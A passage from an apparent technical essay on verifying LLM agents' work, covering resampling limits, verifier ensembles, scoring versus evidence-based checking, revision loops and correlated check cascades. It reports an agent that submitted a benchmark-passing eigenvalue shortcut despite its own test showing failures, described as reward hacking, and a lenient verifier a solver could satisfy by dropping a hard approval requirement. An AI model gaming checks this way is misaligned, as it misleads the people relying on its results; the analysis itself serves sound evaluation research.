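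Reducing false accepts raises the limit much more than reducing false rejects. If the verifier accepted only 10% of wrong answers, 86% of accepted answers would be right. If it instead accepted every right answer and 30% of wrong ones, 69% would be right. A better solver also raises the limit. One that is right 70% of the time reaches 87.5% with the same verifier, and even without a verifier it beats the weaker solver with its verifier and an unlimited budget.

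The 67% limit applies when the system treats all accepted answers alike. It can do better by ranking them with an informative score, or by returning the most common one, as long as the wrong answers don't tend to agree. Voting may not work for outputs such as migration scripts, because five scripts will rarely be identical. It also fails when the candidates share a mistake. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues trained a verifier that compares two solutions and gives its confidence and reasons. They reported that it was especially good at spotting pairs that were wrong in the same way.

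*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on two sets of short programming problems. The verifier was the original set of tests for each problem, and a much larger set of tests determined whether the code was correct. One problem asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted every number to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

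Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. As a result, several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many samples they generated. A builder who hopes to save money by using a cheap solver with many retries should therefore check how many of the solver's accepted answers are wrong.

The accepted answers also got worse as sampling continued, which the simple example above doesn't predict because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. In practice, easy tasks pass within the first few attempts, and the later samples go to hard tasks, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of the tasks in one set as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accepted 25% of wrong solutions and rejected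 no right ones. At these rates, about 84% of the answers accepted at the first attempt would be right, but only 72% of those accepted with unlimited attempts.

They then counted a loss for each wrong answer the system returned. When that loss was four times the value of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models tested, even if computation was free. When the loss was large enough, it was best not to try at all. When it was small, the best number varied a lot between models, because accepted answers got worse much more slowly for some models than for others. The models are old and the problems short, so these numbers won't carry over to a current agent, but the ceiling will still apply to any system that keeps sampling until an imperfect verifier accepts something.

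### Combining several weak verifiers

Combining several weak verifiers can produce a better one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as the share of tasks where at least one candidate is right, minus the share where the system picks a right one. In the worked example with five samples, the gap is 92% − 65%, or 27 percentage points.

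The 33 verifiers were all open models of moderate size. Averaging their scores gives the worst verifier as much influence as the best, and their individual success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points. Weighting each verifier by its accuracy improved selection by up to 11.2 points, but learning such weights normally takes a lot of labeled answers.

Their system, Weaver, mostly avoids the need for labels by looking at how often the verifiers agree. Let p be the share of candidates that are right. For verifier i, let tᵢ be the share of right candidates that it accepts and fᵢ its false-accept rate. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, then

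P(both accept) = p·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢ·fⱼ.

Counting the left side doesn't require knowing which candidates are right. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate equals p·tᵢ + (1 − p)·fᵢ, which gives another equation. Three verifiers are enough to give as many equations as unknown error rates, provided that p is known. Weaver estimates p from a labeled sample of about 1% of the questions. It also discards the verifiers that seem least useful.

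With Llama 3.3 70B as the solver, Weaver averaged 87.7% on a group of reasoning and mathematics tests. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason, averaged 86.7%. Running dozens of verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to predict Weaver's combined scores. The small model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

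Weaver's weak point is its assumption that verifiers err independently. Two verifiers that tend to make the same mistakes agree more often than this assumption predicts, which can lead Weaver to overestimate their accuracy. Shared errors matter for any system that combines several checks.

### Spending more on one score

Kwok and colleagues try to get a better score out of a single model. With their LLM-as-a-Verifier, which averages over the levels of a rating scale, the full score of a run τ on a task x is

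R = (1/CK) Σ p(v | x, c, τ)·φ(v),

where the sum covers C criteria, K repeated evaluations and all the score levels v, p is the model's probability for level v, and φ(v) is the number that stands for that level. The formula offers three ways to spend more on verification: more levels, more repeats and more criteria.

To compare them, the researchers took runs from Terminal-Bench, in which agents do long tasks on a computer's command line. They counted how often the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful run above a failed run at the same task:

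| What they increased | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score levels, from the coarsest setting to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated evaluations, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| Criteria, from any one to three combined | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the run met all the requirements, the output had the right format and the logs were free of errors. Each change raised accuracy by a few points, but even with the best of these settings, the verifier got more than one pair in five wrong. Repeats only average out random variation, so they don't help with a mistake the model makes every time.

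Finer scores helped the verifier distinguish between two attempts to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with that of the new query. The other stopped waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database and took its reference output from there. This was not a valid comparison, and its query failed the benchmark's hidden test. The verifier's written reasoning usually identified the problem, but on a five-point scale the verifier gave both runs the same score in 88 of 100 trials. With averaged scores on the 20-level scale, there were no ties, and the correct run scored higher in 77 trials.

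Comparing every candidate with every other becomes expensive, because 20 candidates make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues use a tournament that skips most of the pointless comparisons:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbors, once in first position and once in second. This cancels out any preference the model has for the run it reads first.
2. Take the few candidates that did best as "pivots".
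3. Compare every other candidate with the pivots, and the pivots with one another.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average result.

Comparing candidates i and j gives i a fraction of a win, 1/(1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))), where the scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A lead of 0.1 counts as 0.525 of a win, and the largest possible lead counts as only 0.73. A single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs among 20 candidates per task raised this to 67.4% and took 13,111 comparisons over the whole benchmark. A tournament with one pivot achieved most of this gain, reaching 65.8% with 2,570 comparisons, about a fifth as many.

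The main result is a score of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, with the verifier choosing among five GPT-5.5 runs per task. A single run scored 83.1%, and a perfect selector would have scored 92.1% on the same runs, so the verifier gained 3.4 of the 9 available points. The reported 98.9% ceiling is for a perfect selector choosing from all runs on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Nearly every task has been solved by at least one system there, but no selector could reach that score from the five GPT-5.5 runs.

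The gain was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software problems. The candidates were one run from each of three models. Selection scored 78.2%, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and a ceiling of 84.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, scored 76.8% on its own, so the two extra runs and the verification added 1.4 points.

The method needs the probabilities of the score levels, which some providers don't reveal. Kwok and colleagues avoid this problem by having GPT-5.5 analyze both runs and passing the analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With one evaluation per pair, this combination was right 80.1% of the time, against 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

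### Asking for evidence instead of a score

Both a score and a vote can rest on nothing more than the agent's own record of what it did. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* instead tries to establish what the agent actually delivered, by running checks on the files and programs it left behind. The process has these steps:

1. **Claims.** One model breaks the run down into claims that could be false, such as "the new table has every row of the old one", and notes which claims depend on others. It does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence what it writes.
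2. **Required checks.** A second model lists the conditions that would make each claim true. For the final result, it works only from the task and the state of the system before the run. It can't see the agent's work, so the agent can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass". A third model looks for conditions that are missing or too strict.
3. **Evidence.** Another model proposes how to check each condition, another runs the check, and another reviews whether the check was adequate and honestly carried out. The system saves what is needed to run it again.
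4. **Verdict.** A program combines the results by fixed rules into one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted.

The rules are deliberately cautious. A check that crashes never counts as a pass. A final result can't be verified from the agent's record alone, and only conclusive evidence can refute it. If the evidence is favorable but not conclusive, the verdict is "supported". A faulty step in the agent's argument doesn't refute the final result, since the result may still be correct. This last rule avoids the problem that step scorers have with long solutions.

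The researchers tested selection on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs each. All five runs had passed in 50 tasks and none had passed in three, so the choice mattered only in the other 36. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* picked a passing run in 30 of these, compared with 24 for LLM-as-a-Verifier using the same model, gpt-5.6-luna.

This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Since gpt-5.6-luna doesn't provide token probabilities, the score-based method had to run without the averaging that is its main feature. Its best published configuration, with a different model, would have got about 28. The researchers also counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied runs had passed. Five verdicts produce ties more easily than fine-grained scores do, and a system that has to deliver one run would sometimes pick the wrong one. The evidence-based method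 also used far more computation. The result is still encouraging, but it doesn't show that evidence beats scores when both methods use the same amount of computation.

The six misses had three causes. In two tasks, the verifier marked a failing run "verified" because its checks relied on the agent's own output. In one of these runs, the agent had recovered a damaged database, and the verifier checked the contents against the agent's repaired copy. In two other tasks, the verifier refuted the only passing run because it read a requirement too literally. For example, it rejected a program for using a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed. In the last two, the decisive checks couldn't run in the test environment. Repeating some evaluations with a stronger model, gpt-5.6-terra, fixed some errors but not the circular database check or the overly literal reading.

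The verifier can also work while the agent is still running. The agent submits claims as it goes, and when a check refutes one, the counterexample goes back to the agent so that it can revise its work. The researchers ran the same agent with and without the verifier:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
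| CyberGym, finding software vulnerabilities | 50 | 37 | 45 |

In one of the FrontierMath problems, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier refuted it by analysis, and the agent then found the right answer. Over all three benchmarks, the agent with the verifier solved 30 tasks that the agent alone failed, and failed nine that the agent alone solved. With one attempt per task in each condition, some of these differences are luck, but luck alone is unlikely to produce an imbalance this large. A bigger problem is that runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and an agent that spent the same time rechecking its own work might have closed part of the gap.

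### Catching a solution that fooled the benchmark

One Terminal-Bench task requires a program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, and its eigenvector, faster than a standard library does. For a matrix A, the eigenvalue λ and eigenvector v must satisfy Av = λv. One agent wrote a shortcut for 2×2 matrices and received full marks.

The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the shortcut gave a wrong eigenvector. The shortcut subtracts the matrix's first entry from λ. When the two are so close that the computer stores them as the same number, the difference becomes zero and the vector is wrong. The benchmark missed this because it checked the answer for only one matrix of each size and used the other 100 only to measure speed.

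*Agent-as-a-Verifier* calls this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task. This seems somewhat strong, since the matrix has entries of around 10²³ and the shortcut is valid in exact arithmetic. But the agent submitted the code even though its own stress test had found a failure of the same type. The case also shows a problem with the selection study, which treats the benchmark's grades as the truth, so correctly refuting a run that the benchmark passed can only lower a verifier's measured accuracy.

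### Choosing between scores and evidence

| | Score-based selection | Evidence-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds per comparison, about five comparisons per task | Tens of minutes per run |
| Ties | Almost none, but many leads are tiny | Likely whenever several runs get the same verdict |
| Left for an auditor | A number, perhaps with some written reasoning | Claims, checks, results and the means to repeat them |
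| Typical failure | Believes a convincing record | Misreads a requirement or checks against the agent's own output |

The clearest difference is in time and money. Each recorded run took about three minutes to produce and cost about two cents, so checking one for evidence takes several times longer than generating it. The extra time is hard to justify for a routine index, but easy to justify for a migration that could lose customer orders.

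Avoiding ties is of limited benefit, because a very small lead is weak evidence that one run is better than another. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* reports scores for 180 runs under the rival method, and 139 of them fell between 0.45 and 0.55. In 14 of the 36 mixed tasks, the best score led the second best by less than 0.02. In the trials with the slow query, the five-point scale tied 88 times but never put the wrong run ahead, whereas the finer scale put the wrong run ahead 23 times. The finer scale is still better if the system must choose immediately. If the system can test further or ask someone, a near-tie is useful information, and a builder should set a minimum lead below which the system doesn't automatically take the top-scoring run.

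Evidence is clearly more useful than a score when somebody has to review the decision later. If a migration fails, a score of 0.53 gives the engineers nothing to investigate. A list of checks may show that nobody compared the order totals, or that the comparison used the wrong copy of the table. The engineers can then add or fix that check.

The two methods can also work together. For the orders table, the company could have programs reject any script that breaks a coded rule, use scores to cut the remaining scripts to two, and then run both on copies of the database to collect evidence. It should take the reference figures, such as the number of orders and their total value, from the original table before the solver changes anything.

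## Sending rejected work back for revision

Selecting among candidates discards the rejected scripts and the verifier's findings about them. In a revision loop, the solver uses those findings to correct the script and resubmits it. This can save a lot of good work, since a 200-line migration script may have only one faulty line.

### How the loop works

1. The solver proposes a script.
2. The verifier checks it against every constraint.
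3. If a constraint fails, the verifier returns a specific objection.
4. The solver revises the script, or explains why the objection is mistaken.
5. The verifier checks the whole revised script, because a repair can break something that worked before.
6. The loop stops when the script passes, when the attempts run out or when no revision could help.

The solver's weights stay the same throughout. (Fine-tuning the solver on rejected work is a different technique.)

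*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop like this for computer simulations of atoms. Several model calls vote on each piece of work before a simulation starts or before the task counts as finished. The result is "pass", "fail" or "revise", and "revise" comes with instructions for the next attempt. For the database company, "fail" would mean refusing the migration outright.

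### What an objection has to contain

Suppose the script for undoing the migration would lose any orders placed after the switch. If the verifier returns only "rejected", the solver has to guess what was wrong. A useful objection includes the violated constraint, the faulty part of the script, evidence of the fault and what a repair must achieve. Here the verifier might explain that the script restores the table from a copy made before the switch, that a test lost three later orders as a result, and that the script must keep orders placed after the switch.

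A bare rejection gives the solver almost no information, so its next attempt is little better than another random sample. In the earlier example of a solver that is right 40% of the time, resampling could not raise the share of right answers above 67%. If a specific objection raises the solver's chance of being right to 70% on every later attempt, and the verifier stays the same, 87.5% of the answers accepted after a rejection are right. The first attempt still gives an accepted right answer 36% of the time and a rejection 46% of the time, so the overall share of right answers rises to 36% + 46% × 87.5%, or about 76%.

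Running the work can supply evidence for an objection, but it doesn't reveal every fault. Park and colleagues give the example of a simulation that should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds. With steps of 10 femtoseconds it crashes, and the error message can go straight back to the solver. If the steps are 3 femtoseconds, however, it finishes with plausible but wrong results. They call this a silent error, and a verifier can only catch it by reading the script. Similarly, an undo script that loses new orders runs without an error message.

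An objection can also include the repair. Wolz (2026), in *Designing an Agentic Tool for AI-Assisted Mathematical Proofs*, found that reviews proposing replacement text worked better than reviews that only named a problem. The finding is plausible, but it comes from observations on ten problems, not a controlled comparison. A verifier that writes the repair is doing part of the solver's job and may be too ready to accept its own text, so a fresh copy of the verifier that hasn't been told who wrote what should do the next check.

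A solver that follows a wrong objection may break something that worked. Park and colleagues used a stronger model for the reviewers than for the agent that writes the simulation scripts, reasoning that the weaker agent couldn't correct bad guidance.

### Why models often miss their own mistakes

In the cheapest revision loop, the solver rereads and corrects its own answer without a separate verifier. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that models rarely repaired their own reasoning without outside feedback. Accuracy often fell because the models also changed right answers to wrong ones. Some earlier work had reported gains, but only because the system stopped revising once the answer matched the known solution, which a company using the solver would not have.

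In the 2025 paper *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui looked for the cause by planting the same errors either in a model's own output or in a message from the user. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors that appeared to be their own, although they could catch the same errors in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. The models therefore seem to have been able to find the errors but often didn't start looking.

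These results come from models without the training that produces today's reasoning models. Reasoning models learn to check and backtrack before they answer, so they correct many mistakes that older models would have left in, but they still miss some. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, asked a model trained to write proofs to grade its own work in the same response. It tended to call a proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws, but it could repair the proof once it had the verifier's objections.

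*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar observation from Google DeepMind. When a separate step showed the model its final solution without the reasoning behind it, the model found flaws it had overlooked. The paper suggests that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may work like supporting evidence and make a wrong conclusion look more likely. The second reason would also explain why the separate risk verifier helped agents that could already identify an action as dangerous.

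The verifier doesn't have to be a different model, as long as it starts fresh. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline of repeated verification and refinement that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The pipeline worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and all three did much worse without it.

### Training a verifier to make honest objections

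DeepSeekMath-V2 shows how to train a verifier for this job. The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier earned a higher reward the closer its score came to theirs.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving 0 to a proof that deserves 0, even if it invents the mistake it reports. An invented mistake is useless to a solver trying to repair the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems the verifier lists exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained just as accurate. The true improvement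 may be somewhat smaller, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier that the verifier had been trained to satisfy.

The proof writer, or generator, then learned to assess itself. After each proof, it wrote its own list of problems and its own score. Provided that the format was correct, its reward was

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-assessment).

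The verifier supplies the first factor and the meta-verifier the last. If the list of problems is of full quality, the rewards are:

| Proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

A generator always benefits from writing a correct proof, but if it fails, it does better when it reports the failure. Its best strategy is to find and fix as many problems as possible before submitting.

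At its simplest, the finished system revises a proof until the generator gives itself full marks or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, proofs improved substantially as the number of attempts rose. For the hardest problems, the system combines revision with selection:

1. Write 64 proofs and check each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 reports.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
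3. Pair each with eight of its reports, preferring those that found problems, and write a revised proof for each pair.
4. Add the revised proofs to the pool and repeat, up to 16 times, or until one proof passes all 64 checks.

Human experts graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had all passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. This is good evidence that the objections were meaningful, although there were only 24 problems and all were known to have solutions.

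Requiring 64 passes is very strict. If the verifier spots a given flaw on only 5% of readings, a proof with that flaw has a 4% chance of getting through. But if the verifier invents a flaw on 2% of readings, a perfect proof has only a 27% chance. This explains why the quality of the objections matters so much to a system that checks its work this many times. (Both figures treat the readings as independent, so they don't apply to a flaw that the model always misses.)

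### How many of Aletheia's accepted proofs were right

Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini Deep Think. They take turns until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. Unlike DeepSeekMath-V2, Aletheia worked on problems with no known solution.

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

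The results look very different from those on two sets of test problems:

| Problems | Aletheia returned a solution | Share right, among those returned |
|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-style problems | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| Exercises at PhD level | Fewer than 60% | More than 82% |
| 700 open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 31.5% technically correct, 6.5% as intended |

The Erdős run used an earlier base model, which explains part of the difference, but the share of problems Aletheia could solve probably matters more. If Aletheia never rejected a correct answer of its own, it failed to solve 625 of the gradable problems and returned a flawed answer to 137 of those, or 22%. (If it did reject some, the percentage is higher.) On problems it could solve 95% of the time, the same 22% would make only about 1% of its returned answers wrong. A revision loop can therefore do very well on a benchmark and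 still return mostly wrong answers when the company gives it tasks beyond the solver's ability.

The 50 answers that were correct but didn't address the intended question had other causes. Some questions in the database had errors or omissions that made them too easy. More often, Aletheia used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions listed on the database's website. A verifier that interprets the question the same way won't catch the mistake, and further revision only improves an answer to the wrong question. Formal verification, in which a program checks every logical step, doesn't catch it either. The database company can avoid this problem by writing definitions into the constraints. If "no downtime" means that customers can place orders throughout the switch, the verifier needs that definition before it checks the script.

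The loop made the work feasible by reducing 700 problems to 212 answers, but the mathematicians still had to check whether each solution answered the intended question and whether somebody had already published it. These checks took them the most time and cut the number of apparently new autonomous solutions from nine to five.

Even so, Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia's ability to give up made their research with it more efficient. It returned nothing for more than 40% of the PhD-level exercises. Aletheia also did better than Deep Think on the same base model at every level of computation they tried, even when Deep Think used more computation than Aletheia. They couldn't control Aletheia's total computation precisely, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the improvement came from more than extra computation.

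### When running the code helps

Programs are easier to check than proofs because a computer can run them. *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when the results of running code help a model solve competitive programming problems. In these contests, the solver sees a few public tests, but its program must pass a larger hidden set to count as correct.

Their model divides the loop into rounds. In each round, the system accepts a wrong program, accepts a right one or carries on. Let q be the highest plausible chance of accepting a wrong program in a round, and h the lowest plausible chance of accepting a right one, given that the loop is still running. If these stay the same over T rounds, the chance that the system accepts a right program before it accepts a wrong one is at least

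(1 − q)ᵀ − (1 − h)ᵀ.

The first term is a lower limit on the chance of accepting no wrong programs in T rounds. The second is an upper limit on the chance of accepting no programs. With q = 5%, h = 20% and five rounds, the guarantee is 77.4% − 32.8%, or about 45%. With q = 10%, it falls to 26%. Feedback therefore helps if it makes the next program more likely to be right or if the same tests keep wrong programs out, but a loop that produces better programs can still do badly if its tests are weak.

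CP-Agent has four additions to a plain model. A validator runs the public tests and returns any failure to the solver. A prober runs short pieces of code to test ideas before the solver commits to them. A third component writes extra tests, and a memory stores past repairs. Adding them one at a time to DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat gave these results on 167 problems from LiveCodeBench Pro:

| System | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
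|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.8% | $0.002 |
| With validator | 43.7% | $0.023 |
| With prober | 44.3% | $0.027 |
| With extra tests | 46.1% | $0.043 |
| With memory of past repairs | 48.5% | $0.035 |

Almost 80% of the improvement came from the validator. But the validator used more than ten times as much computation per problem, and some of the gain would probably have come from sampling several programs and keeping one that passed the public tests. Loops with tests also don't always help. AlphaCodium, an earlier workflow, solved 24.5% with the same model, slightly less than the model alone. DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, the reasoning version of the model, solved 58.1% without any of these additions, so a builder should try a better solver before building an elaborate loop around a weak one.

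Automatic checks can also produce bad objections, as the extra tests did. The system generates inputs and has 16 simple, slow programs compute the answer to each. It keeps a test if at least nine of them agree. Among 117 programs that had passed the public tests, 51 were wrong, and the extra tests caught 40 of these. They also rejected 19 of the 66 correct programs (29%), sending them back for repairs they didn't need. The share of wrong programs among those that passed fell from 44% to 19%. The solver should be able to challenge a failed test, and the system should keep the earlier version in case the revision is worse.

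The weakest solver, GPT-4o, gained the least in absolute terms, rising from 5.4% to 10.2%. One reason is that it had to write its own extra tests, and it produced a usable set for only 39.5% of the problems, compared with 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat. Both models nearly doubled their scores, though.

### When to stop

| The loop stops when | Main risk |
|---|---|
| The solver is satisfied | It overlooks its own mistakes |
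| The verifier accepts once | Every extra round gives bad work another chance to pass |
| Every one of many checks passes | One invented problem blocks good work |
| The attempts run out | The system returns its latest attempt as if it had passed |

Most systems combine the last of these with one of the others. Later rounds of revision usually add less than earlier ones. In one test, CP-Agent with its memory had produced a correct program for 60.2% of problems by the first submission, 67.5% by the second and 69.9% by the third. As with resampling, anything the verifier accepts late in the loop deserves more suspicion.

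*EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) turns engineering problems, such as scheduling power plants, into mathematical models and solves them. Its verifier compares the model with the original problem. To prevent endless loops, the verifier is instructed to relax its standards after more than five consecutive rejections, and to reject only fundamental errors after more than eight.

From the start, the instructions tell the verifier to "promote convergence", to pass the work by default and to welcome changes that relax or remove constraints when a problem seems to have no solution. But the main text of *EngiAgent* describes a strict verifier that does not allow arbitrary deletion of hard constraints. In the company's case, the owner's approval is a hard constraint, and a solver that can't get it could satisfy a verifier with those instructions by dropping the requirement.

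Leniency after repeated rejections can make the verifier much more likely to accept a bad script. Suppose that no acceptable script exists and that the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, independently each time. Over ten rounds, a bad script gets through 65% of the time, which is already alarming. If the verifier starts accepting half of the bad scripts after six rejections, the figure rises to 97%. Repeated rejection is evidence that the task may be impossible, so it is a and poor reason to lower the standard for acceptance.

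The published results don't show that this harmed EngiAgent. With GPT-4o, it produced numerical solutions to 35 of 53 problems, and 34 of these met all the mandatory constraints according to numerical checks and human experts. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 42 and 40. Removing the verifier greatly reduced the number of feasible solutions, so even a lenient verifier was useful. But Zhou and colleagues did not test a verifier that kept the same standard throughout, so the effect of the leniency is unknown. EngiAgent could also hand the repair to a different agent after repeated failures, which is a less risky way to break a deadlock. Turning this off slightly increased retries without noticeably changing the quality of the solutions.

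For the migration, the company could allow three revisions and have the verifier apply the same standard to each. If the same constraint fails twice for the same reason, another revision is unlikely to help, so the system should pass the script and the objections to an administrator. The solver may point out that two constraints conflict, or ask for an exception, but only the person responsible for a constraint should be able to change it. If the attempts run out, the system should report that it found no acceptable script, even if the last one had only a small fault.

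## Working out what each added check is worth

The company's verifier accepts 30 of the 100 unsafe changes, and those 30 make up 3.4% of everything it accepts. To lower that figure, the company could add a second check and run a change only if both checks accept it. The second check is worth having only if it catches some of those 30 changes, and the company can't tell how many it will catch from its error rates alone.

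### If the checks make independent mistakes

Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first, and is no more likely to accept an unsafe change because the first check did. It then accepts 9 of the 30 remaining unsafe changes (30%) and 812 of the 855 remaining safe ones (95%). The share of accepted changes that are unsafe falls from 3.4% to 1.1%.

This is easier to extend to more checks in terms of odds, here the number of safe changes for every unsafe one. Before any check the odds are 900 to 100, or 9. Each check multiplies them by the share of good proposals it accepts, divided by the share of bad ones it accepts. For these checks the ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17, so the odds rise to 28.5 after one check and 90 after two. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the general rule:

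odds after k checks = odds before × (t/a)ᵏ,

where t is the true-accept rate (one minus the false-reject rate) and a is the false-accept rate. Five such checks would leave about one unsafe change in 2,900. A check that accepts good and bad proposals equally often multiplies the odds by 1, so it is worthless however strict it is.

Each check also rejects some safe changes. The first stops 70 unsafe changes and rejects 45 safe ones. The second stops only 21 more unsafe changes and rejects another 43 safe ones. The company therefore loses about two safe changes for every unsafe one the second check stops, compared with fewer than one for the first.

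### If the checks share mistakes

The rule depends on the checks making independent mistakes, and two language models reading the same script probably don't. Let r be the correlation between the two verdicts on unsafe changes. (The letter stood for the false-reject rate earlier.) It is 0 if the checks err independently and 1 if they always agree. When both checks have the false-accept rate a, the share of bad proposals that pass both is

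a² + r·a(1 − a).

The first term is the share of unsafe changes that would pass both checks if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra share that passes because the checks make the same mistakes. With a = 0.3 and r = 0.3, the total is 0.09 + 0.063 = 0.153. About 15 unsafe changes pass instead of 9, and the unsafe share of everything that passes rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. If r is 1, the formula gives a, and the second check adds nothing.

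By the same formula, the second check accepts a + r(1 − a), or 51%, of the unsafe changes that passed the first. It therefore catches only 49% of them, although it catches 70% of unsafe changes when used on its own. The second check stops 15 unsafe changes and rejects 43 safe ones, or roughly three safe changes for each unsafe one stopped. That is worthwhile if the alternative is lost customer orders, but not if most of the unsafe changes would only slow down an internal report.

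These figures assume that the checks wrongly reject safe changes independently. If those mistakes also had a correlation of 0.3, the second check would reject 30 more safe changes instead of 43, because it would often reject changes that the first had already rejected. Shared false rejections are therefore less of a problem than shared false accepts.

### Why later checks catch less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends the calculation to any number of checks. Its main idea is that some bad proposals fool a verifier more easily than others. A verifier will rarely approve a script that drops a table without copying it first, but it will often approve one that locks a busy table for an hour. If each bad proposal has its own probability α of passing a check, and the verdicts on that proposal are otherwise independent, the share of bad proposals that pass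 k checks is the average of αᵏ over all bad proposals.

The first check removes mostly the obvious mistakes, so those that reach the second are harder to catch, and those that reach the third are harder still. Han uses a standard family of curves, the Beta distributions, to describe how α varies. With the rates used here, the first five checks would accept 30%, 51%, 62%, 69% and 74% of the bad proposals that reach them, and the tenth would accept 86%.

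The table shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong when half of the solver's answers are wrong and the checks never reject a right one. The middle columns give Han's figures for a false-accept rate of 30% and a correlation of 0 or 0.3. The last column applies the same theory to a verifier with a blind spot, meaning errors it accepts almost every time.

| Checks | Independent | Correlated at 0.3 | Correlated at 0.3, with a blind spot |
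|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 10.2% |

Someone who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 20 with five checks and about 3,000 with ten. If checks are independent, each extra one cuts failures by a factor of about 3.3. In the middle model, doubling the number of checks eventually cuts failures by a factor of about three. All three columns give the same failure rate after one check, so testing the verifier alone can't establish which one applies.

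In the last column, 11.4% of wrong answers always pass, and each check accepts 21% of the rest. The false-accept rate and correlation are the same as in the previous column, so the first two rows match. After that, the blind spot limits the gain from further checks. If a share s of bad proposals always passes, no number of checks can multiply the odds by more than 1/s, which is about 9 here. The false-accept rate and correlation are therefore enough to calculate the value of a second check, but not of a tenth.

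These results are theoretical, and Han tested them only on synthetic data. In one test, a model fitted to eight verdicts on each simulated error predicted that 95.4% of answers would be right after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the fitting method works when the data follow the model's assumptions. Real verifiers might not fit those assumptions, and the correlation of 0.3 is an example, not a measurement.

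### When another check does harm

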